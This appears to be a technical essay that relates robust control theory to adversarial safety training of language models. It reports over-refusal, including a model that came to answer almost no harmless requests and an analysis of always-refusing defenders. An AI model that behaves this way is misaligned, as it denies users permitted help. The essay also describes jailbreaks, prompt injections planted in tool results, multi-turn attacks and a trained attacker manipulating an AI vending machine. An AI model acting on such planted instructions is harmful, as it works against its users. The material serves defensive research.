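For the boat under the LQ regulator, the true squared gain is 2. If an adversary runs a current of speed 1 for one time unit, the measured ratio is 0.74. A current lasting ten time units gives 1.80, and one lasting 100 gives 1.98. A test with only the shortest current would put the gain at √0.74, or 0.86, because the adversary is weak. This estimate must be too low, since no controller for this boat can have a worst-case gain below 1.

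Another problem with the ratios in the quadrotor table is that dividing by a small disturbance inflates the contribution of errors that the wind did not cause. For a linear plant that starts from rest, doubling the disturbance leaves the ratio unchanged. But on the quadrotor's first path, RDDPG's average ratio fell from 247 in the lightest wind to 59 at 15 m/s, although the stronger wind caused larger errors. At 20 m/s, DDPG had a better ratio than RDDPG, although RDDPG's total cost was much lower.

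The quadrotor's cost also includes a negative constant at every step as a bonus for staying on course. If the bonuses outweigh the errors, J is negative at any γ, even zero. The condition J ≤ 0 then gives no information about how well the controller attenuates disturbances.

Lee and Lee state that their ratio depends on one pair of policies, is not a maximum over disturbances and gives no formal H-infinity guarantee, which they leave to future work. A designer can use the ratio to compare adversaries for a fixed controller, since a higher value proves that the earlier adversary was not the worst. A lower value after further training could mean either that the controller has improved or that the adversary has become worse at finding its weaknesses.

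### When robust training improves ordinary performance

No policy can beat the best nominal policy in nominal conditions. For linear plants, where the LQ regulator is known to be optimal, robustness therefore cannot lower the average cost in those conditions. If robust training improves a neural policy's ordinary returns, standard training did not find the best policy.

On the two-link pendulum, DDPG's cost in ordinary conditions was 30 times CoDRA's, so DDPG still had a great deal to learn after 100,000 steps. Random forces with no adversary reduced the cost from about 2.4 to 0.91, roughly two thirds of the way to CoDRA's 0.08. Much of the improvement may therefore come from seeing more varied states, although the learned adversary added something that random forces did not. On the single pole, random forces raised the cost, but they were also poorly matched to the adversary. Their standard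 deviation was 3, so they exceeded its limit of 2.5 about 40 per cent of the time.

Tessler and colleagues found that adversarial training raised returns on most of the robots they tested, even without perturbations. One possible reason is that the adversary helps exploration by making the agent try actions it would not have chosen. The probabilistic version beat ordinary DDPG on Hopper even without the random noise that DDPG normally needs for exploration. The robust objective may also act as a regulariser, steering the learner away from policies that depend on precise actions.

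To separate the two explanations, they collected training data without the adversary's interference but kept the robust objective. The noisy version kept most of its improvement, which supports regularisation as the explanation. The probabilistic version lost its improvement, so it seems to need both the objective and the adversary's actions. Each configuration used only five seeds, and the explanation may differ between robots.

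In the same paper, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG on the single inverted pendulum. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper did not suit the task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance. Seven years later, Lee and Lee also found poor nominal costs for both action-robust versions on a single pendulum with α = 0.1. Performance also fell when Tessler and colleagues updated the adversary more often than the agent, but the agent then received fewer updates, which could also explain the drop.

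Results elsewhere are mixed too. When tested without an adversary, the best RARL policies of 2017 scored higher than the baseline on two robots and slightly lower on two others. Schott and colleagues report better unattacked returns with p = 0.6 than with attacks of fixed or random size, which shows that careful control of the adversary can reduce the performance that adversarial training loses in ordinary conditions. In language models, this loss can take the form of refusing harmless requests.

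A fair test of how much robust training lowers nominal performance therefore needs a well-trained ordinary policy for comparison, with as much simulation and tuning as the robust policy. Against a weak baseline, robust training can appear to do no harm or even to improve nominal performance. The improvement is still real for a designer who would otherwise have used that baseline, but better exploration or longer training might provide it without an adversary.

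### Less cautious designs

Control theorists have long looked for ways to keep a worst-case bound while giving up less performance in ordinary conditions. Mixed H2/H-infinity design minimises the average cost subject to a limit on the worst-case gain. Bernstein and Haddad worked on this problem in 1988, and Rotea and Khargonekar treated the case of full state feedback in 1991.

For the boat, we can solve the mixed design problem among constant feedback gains. A rule u = −kx has a worst-case gain of √(1 + 1/k²), so a limit of γ requires k ≥ 1/√(γ² − 1). The LQ regulator already meets the limit γ = 2, so the mixed design does not increase the average cost. At γ = 1.1, the smallest permitted k is 2.18 and the average cost is 1.32, compared with 1.41 for the standard H-infinity design. At γ = 1.01, the costs are 3.60 and 3.63. Mixed design avoids the extra average cost of doing better than the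 specified bound, but the average cost is still high when that bound is nearly optimal. Lee and colleagues add that such methods often lack a simple formula for the controller and do not show in advance how much a given bound will reduce nominal performance.

Regret-based control (Goel and Hassibi, 2020, 2021; Hazan, Kakade and Singh, 2020) instead minimises regret, the extra cost relative to a better-informed controller. This does not penalise the controller for costs that no controller could have prevented, such as the energy needed to hold the boat against a steady current.

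The boat's controller can also be judged against a pilot who knows the whole current in advance. At frequency ω, that pilot's cost per unit of disturbance energy is 1/(1 + ω²), half the LQ regulator's. The regulator's regret, which is its cost minus the pilot's, is therefore largest for slow currents, where it approaches 1. Among constant feedback gains, √3 gives the smallest worst-case regret, 0.5. Its average cost in noise and its worst-case gain are both 1.15, so it lies between the regulator and the near-optimal H-infinity designs. This method spares the designer from choosing γ, but the designer still has to choose the better-informed pilot as the standard.

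Worst-case design is especially cautious when the disturbance comes from other people or machines with their own aims. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, let each player prepare for an imagined adversary that stays near the other players' expected behaviour. If the others are expected to choose v and the adversary chooses d, the player minimises

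max over d of [cost(u, d) − m|d − v|²].

When m is very large, the adversary has to follow v, and the solution is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. As m falls, the player prepares for larger departures from v. If the objective also penalizes d directly, the limit m = 0 is the H-infinity problem.

Velasevic and colleagues prove that, with enough robustness, their infinite-horizon linear-quadratic game has a steady equilibrium, and that repeated best replies can find it if they start close enough. Each best reply is an H-infinity design. In their simulations of vehicle platoons, inventories and networks, strategic robustness protected players against wrongly predicted behaviour and sometimes lowered their costs even when the predictions were right, which they call a "free lunch".

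A small example shows how this can happen. Two pilots share a boat that is 1 unit from its mark. Each chooses a correction, u₁ or u₂, and has a cost equal to the square of their own correction plus (1 + u₁ + u₂)². At the Nash equilibrium, each chooses −1/3 and has a cost of 0.222. Both costs would fall if both pilots made slightly larger corrections, but neither pilot gains by doing so alone. If each prepares for the other to do too little, with m = 2, each chooses −0.4 and has a cost of 0.200, the lowest they could reach by agreeing on equal corrections.

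The gain comes from the pilots' failure to cooperate, so it does not contradict the rule that a single controller cannot beat its nominal optimum. The gain disappears if the pilots become too cautious. As m falls towards 1, each correction approaches −0.5 and each pilot's cost rises towards 0.25, which is higher than at the Nash equilibrium.

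## Language models trained against an attacking model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful help, but some users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get the help anyway. Developers also look for jailbreaks by attacking their own models, which is called red teaming. They have usually done this in rounds, collecting attacks on a finished model and then retraining it on these attacks. Several groups now train an attacking model alongside the one they want to protect, as RARL did for robots. They call the adversary the attacker and the agent the defender.

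### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both attacker and defender. Each round of the method, Self-RedTeam, starts with a seed prompt, either a harmful request or a harmless one of similar form. As the attacker, the model rewrites the seed to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten prompt. The model reasons before writing in both roles, but in each role it has no access to its reasoning from the other.

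A second model, the judge, classifies whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The defender's payoff is the sum of two rewards, one for avoiding a harmful response and one for refusing exactly when the prompt is harmful. The table shows the totals if each reward is +1 or −1.

| Prompt | Response | Avoiding harm | Refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
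| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's payoff is the negative of this total. Half of the seeds are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything averages 1, half of the maximum. Two smaller rewards fall outside the zero-sum game. Both roles receive one for using the required format, and the attacker receives another for preserving the seed's intent. Without the intent reward, the attacker could turn every seed into a harmful request, and the defender would learn to refuse everything.

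### Why a defender at equilibrium is safe

Liu and colleagues prove a safety theorem for a simpler payoff r between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a plain refusal exactly 0. Under the theorem, if the attacker and defender are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a defender at equilibrium gives an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker that always sends this prompt keeps the payoff at −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium payoff is also −1. But the defender could raise the payoff to 0 by refusing everything, so the pair was not at equilibrium.

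This mirrors the H-infinity game, where the disturbance player can always secure zero by doing nothing.

The theorem does not ensure that the defender is useful, because a defender that always refuses also satisfies it. Such a defender can be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only a prompt to which no response scores above 0, the defender cannot improve on refusing. The attacker cannot improve by changing prompts either, because refusal scores 0 on every prompt. The payoff used in training avoids this problem by penalising refusals of harmless prompts.

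Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem still covers the training objective if one treats the extra requirements as constraints on the two players. One of their examples is that the defender must not refuse harmless queries. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this constraint excludes. Repairing the proof requires assuming that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt. This is true if the defender can always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is the difficult part of the task.

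The guarantee also depends on the judge, because a harmful answer that the judge misclassifies as safe counts as safe under the theorem.

Finally, nobody can check directly that training has reached an equilibrium, because a test can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. But a test can show that training has not reached an equilibrium. After training, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters still gave harmful answers to 48.9 per cent of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test set, so it was far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

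### Results and a retest by another group

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Attack success fell on almost every test of harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, for example, it fell from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 74.2 to 37.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 14B.

Training the attacker made the 14B model more resistant to attacks from WildJailbreak. When the model trained against a fixed set of attacks instead, 50.5 per cent of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. Both versions also trained on ordinary supervised examples, and on Llama the two kinds of training took about the same time, so longer training is unlikely to explain the difference. On another test set, DAN, the two versions scored almost the same.

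The supervised examples preserve ordinary performance. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a strong reference model, the original 14B model won 36.9 per cent of comparisons. Self-play alone reduced this to 21.0 per cent, and adding the examples raised it to 38.1 per cent. But the examples also raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 27.2 to 37.2 per cent.

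In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) retested the released Qwen models with a different judge. The retest is separate from the original work, but they had a stake in the result because they were proposing a competing method. The table shows both groups' results for the 7B model, in per cent.

| Test | Liu: before | Liu: after | Wen: before | Wen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 30.3 | 17.9 | 36.5 | 25.5 |
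| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 86.4 | 48.9 | 70.1 | 44.2 |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 27.8 | 16.1 | 36.3 | 23.7 |
| Attack success, DAN | 39.0 | 22.2 | 32.7 | 32.3 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 90.4 |

The retest confirmed most of the improvements. The exceptions were DAN, where the improvement almost disappeared, and XSTest, where the trained model refused more harmless requests instead of fewer.

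### Refusing too much

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the language-model counterpart of poor nominal performance. Liu and colleagues report that LLM-LAT, an earlier adversarial training method, almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B but reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent. The resulting model comes close to the always-refusing defender that the safety theorem permits.

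Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that training a model against an attacker can reduce over-refusal. Their method, MAGIC, trains the attacker and defender as separate models. They compared it with training on harmful prompts that no attacker had rewritten, and with training against a fixed attacker. The table gives results for the 7B Qwen model, in per cent.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered, XSTest |
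|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| No attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

Training without an attacker made the model safer on WildJailbreak than MAGIC did, but the model refused half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. MAGIC's attacker also rewrites harmless seeds, so the defender practises distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. On this test, the trained attacker made the model more useful but did not lower the attack success rate.

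### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker at OpenAI on a much larger scale, concentrating on prompt injections. These are instructions planted in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. They are especially dangerous when the model can run programs, send messages or change files.

In each training run, the attacker may edit one tool result or a few unprivileged files that the defender will read. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the content it is going to edit. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times, but only the final version counts. Automatic checks give a reward of zero to attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing the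 user's task, so it gains nothing by stopping work.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a collection of defenders, using roughly as much computing power as OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, though Wallace and colleagues give no figures for this. They also trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders. Attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Training against a population of defenders keeps the attacker varied, whereas opponent populations for robots were meant to keep the agent from overfitting.

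OpenAI then added attacks from GPT-Red to the training of GPT-5.6. All of the following results are OpenAI's own:

- In an internal copy of a 2025 prompt injection competition, GPT-Red's attack success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4 per cent.
- GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks. On the stronger half, and on datasets and a whole area of work (agentic coding) kept out of its training, the share of attacks it resisted ranged from just over 50 per cent on the hardest set to 89 per cent on the easiest.
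- On attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent.
- GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, after a person corrected one grading error.

The 4 per cent figure is hard to interpret as a worst case, because GPT-Red also supplied the attacks used in GPT-5.6's training. It could adapt its drafts during the test, but the result does not show how well a new attacker trained against the finished model would do. The gameplay filter for robots did far worse against such an adversary. An average rate also does not show how failures are distributed. If every attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed is 87 per cent. But if the model always failed in a few scenarios and never in the rest, repeated attempts at the same scenario would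 not raise the attacker's chance of success.

In another respect the test was harsher than real use, because it left out the protections OpenAI places around the model. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

GPT-Red was also effective outside its training environments. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

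### Whether the game is zero-sum

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a zero-sum payoff makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which neither helps with a harmless request nor handles a harmful one well. Training then rewards attacks that confuse the defender instead of attacks that mislead it about what the user wants.

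In their method, AdvGame, the attacker tries to get full compliance when the seed is harmful and, when it is harmless, the evasive answer that would suit a harmful one. Gibberish achieves neither goal. The attacker and defender are separate models because a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe to deploy. The judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable.

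The change makes training more useful but narrows what an equilibrium could guarantee. An attacker that is not rewarded for causing gibberish will not search for prompts that produce it, so those failures can remain. RACER made a similar tradeoff when it discouraged its adversary from knocking the robot over.

AdvGame also penalises both models for moving away from a reference model. With a penalty weight λ, the defender's best response distribution to a prompt x is proportional to

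π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/λ),

where π_ref is the reference model and R(x, y) the reward for response y. The attacker does not appear in this formula. Paulus and colleagues accordingly observe that the defender's problem separates into one problem for each prompt and has a solution that does not depend on the attacker.

If so, the attacker's role is to select the defender's training prompts. This selection matters a great deal when the defender can train on only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

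The independence holds only if the prompt reveals what kind of seed it came from. Suppose the attacker rewrites some harmful and some harmless seeds into the same ambiguous question, and a correct decision to answer or refuse is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. The defender should answer if 70 per cent of these questions come from harmless seeds, but refuse if only 30 per cent do. Its best response therefore depends on the attacker, because it sees the question but not the seed.

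### A defender that moves second

Wen and colleagues keep the zero-sum safety reward but treat the game as sequential, with the defender seeing the attacker's prompt before responding. They therefore use a stricter solution, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, even those the attacker would never send.

This matters if the defender chooses its responses at random. Suppose that the equilibrium payoff in Liu and colleagues' simpler game is 0, and that on some prompt the attacker never sends, a helpful answer would score 0.5. A defender that responds to this prompt helpfully two times out of three and unsafely the third time averages

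(2/3) × 0.5 − (1/3) × 1 = 0.

The attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt, so an ordinary Nash equilibrium permits this behaviour. Liu and colleagues' guarantee then covers only the average score. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out this behaviour because the defender must give only the highest-scoring responses to that prompt. Refusal is always available and scores at least 0, so every response the defender gives must also score at least 0.

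The stricter theorem does not make the equilibrium easier to reach. MAGIC approximates the equilibrium by training the two models alternately, a method that can be unstable even on linear plants.

In Wen and colleagues' tests on the 7B model, attack success on WildGuardTest was 2.3 per cent for MAGIC and 25.5 per cent for Self-RedTeam. But the judge in these tests had supplied MAGIC's training reward, while Self-RedTeam had trained with another judge. When GPT-4o judged both models under five automated attack methods, MAGIC's advantage was 4 to 12 percentage points. It is also unclear whether the sequential formulation caused the improvement, because MAGIC also differs from Self-RedTeam in using separate models and in first teaching its attacker 20 ways to rewrite a request.

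### Attack collapse and forgotten defences

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways this kind of training can go wrong. The attacker may settle on a few successful strategies, so the defender never trains against the rest. The defender may also become vulnerable again to earlier attacks once the attacker moves on to new ones.

MAGIC tested its attacker on four models that the attacker had not trained against. Halfway through training, the attacker succeeded in 43.9 per cent of attempts on average. By the end, it succeeded in only 14.3 per cent, less than the 33.5 per cent for an untrained attacker. A low attack success rate late in training can therefore mean that the attacker has become weaker.

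DACE sorts attacks into 120 classes, combining 12 kinds of harm with 10 styles, and gives the attacker an extra reward for using rare classes. In the last 15 training steps, its attacks covered 88 per cent of the classes, compared with 46 per cent for MAGIC. Yu and colleagues define collapse through entropy, a measure of how evenly attacks are spread over the classes, but the two methods had similar entropy, at 72 and 71 per cent of the maximum. The drop in success against other models is stronger evidence of collapse. The success rate of DACE's attacker on the same four models kept rising, from 63.5 to 67.7 per cent.

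To prevent forgetting, DACE keeps successful attacks in a pool and returns to them during the defender's training. For each attack it records s successes and f failures and estimates the current chance of success as

(1 + s)/(2 + s + f).

A new attack starts with one success and an estimated chance of success of 2/3. Every round, the program reduces each attack's counts of successes and failures by 10 per cent, because old results are less informative about the current defender. It then draws a random value from the probability distribution for each attack's chance of success and replays the attacks with the highest values. This favours attacks that are likely to succeed while still sometimes retrying uncertain ones.

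No attacker from an earlier round succeeded in more than 1.9 per cent of attempts against a later DACE defender, so forgetting did not appear in this test. The main text relies on previous work for evidence of forgetting in earlier methods. With GPT-4o as judge, DACE had a lower attack success rate than MAGIC under all five automated attack methods on three base models. Under the strongest attack, DACE's rate on the 7B Qwen model was still 42.8 per cent.

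### How the game differs from H-infinity control

The table compares these games with the linear H-infinity game in which the controller reads the full state.

| | H-infinity control | Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and DACE | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Linear differential equation | Usually one prompt and one response | A task that continues after the attack |
| Disturbance set | All signals of finite energy | Text that should keep the seed's intent | Text or images in permitted places |
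| Price on the adversary | γ² per unit of energy | At most a penalty for departing from a reference model | Rules on validity, with limited test queries |
| Information | Controller sees the state but not the disturbance | Defender sees the prompt but not the seed | Defender sees the planted text but not which text is hostile |
| Value | Computed from P | Unknown for the trained models | Unknown |
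| Certificate | Riccati solution | None | None |

If prompts and responses have a maximum length, a game with text has finitely many of each, and the defender receives the prompt before it responds. If the judge also scores only the text, the game has a saddle point without randomisation and without the doubtful assumptions made for RARL. At this saddle point, the defender gives the best response to every prompt, and the attacker sends the prompt whose best response scores lowest. As with RARL, though, a network of limited size may be unable to represent such a defender, and training may not find it.

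As in H-infinity control, the designer commits first. A developer releases a model and users then choose their attacks, so the useful guarantee covers the worst prompts for that particular model, which corresponds to the upper value of the control game. An attacker trained alongside the defender tests earlier versions of the model, so developers still have to test the final version against new attacks.

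### Unlikely text as a priced disturbance

The penalty in AdvGame is the closest counterpart to the penalty on disturbance energy in H-infinity control. It is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker's distribution over prompts has moved from the reference model's. If the reference is unit-variance Gaussian noise and the attacker shifts it by w, the divergence is |w|²/2, so the penalty equals the energy penalty γ²|w|² with γ² = λ/2.

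For a fixed defender, let R be the attacker's reward and define

V = λ log E_ref[exp(R/λ)],

where the average is over prompts from the reference model. This has the same form as the objective in risk-sensitive control. Every possible attacker then satisfies

average R ≤ V + λ · (KL divergence from the reference).

This resembles the H-infinity bound on output energy, with V in place of the initial store.

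The resemblance gives little practical protection. Self-RedTeam uses a similar penalty with a weight of 0.01. Suppose R lies between 0 and 1 and an attacker always sends the same 60-token prompt. If each token has a probability of one in seven under the reference model, the divergence is 117 and the penalty is 1.17. The bound is then higher than the largest possible reward, so it doesn't rule out any value of R.

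Ordinary sampling also cannot estimate V. Suppose one prompt always succeeds, all others fail, and the reference model writes the successful one once in 10²⁰ attempts. With λ = 0.01, this prompt raises V from 0 to 0.54, but a test with a billion samples would almost certainly miss it. For a linear plant, the Riccati equation accounts for every disturbance without sampling, but no comparable equation is known for a language model.

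### Conversations, tools and new tasks

A game with one prompt and one response has no state that carries over to a later move, but a conversation does, because each reply becomes part of what both sides work with next. An attacker can spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking turns and adjust each one to the last reply. Unlike the disturbance player in the H-infinity game, a jailbreaker cannot plan everything in advance, because the model's weights are usually secret and its replies may be random.

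Models trained mainly on single turns are still weak against multi-turn attacks. X-Teaming, an automated method, makes several multi-turn attack plans for each harmful request. In Liu and colleagues' tests on models trained with Self-RedTeam, it succeeded for 62 to 80 per cent of requests, depending on the model. The table gives results for the 7B Qwen model, in per cent, as reported by Wen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues.

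| Training | Requests for which at least one of ten plans worked | Individual plans that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 50.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| MAGIC | 85.4 | 43.0 |
| DACE | 79.1 | 37.5 |

A model that uses tools also acts on a physical or digital state outside the conversation. If a planted instruction makes it delete files or send out a password, later good behaviour does not undo the damage. The smallest safety margin during the run, as in aircraft collision avoidance, is therefore a better payoff than an average score. GPT-Red's training includes settings with tools, but its attacker usually acts at only one point in a run, unlike a disturbance that continues throughout. Wallace and colleagues say they have trained less on attacks spread over several turns and plan to extend that training.

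H-infinity control also offers an analogy for why safety training for one task may fail on another. A gain bound is calculated for a particular plant. The boat's γ = 2 design has a worst-case gain of 1.32, but if the same feedback controls a boat that drifts away from its mark at a rate equal to its distance, the worst-case gain rises to 9.9. The new plant differs from the old one by more than the small-gain theorem allows.

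A designer can calculate this allowance for the boat before using the controller on a new plant, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far chat is from coding for a language model, or of how large a difference a defence can tolerate. The comparison explains how a defence could fail on a new task, but developers cannot use it to predict which tasks will cause a failure. They have to test for that, as OpenAI did when it kept agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's training against prompt injections.
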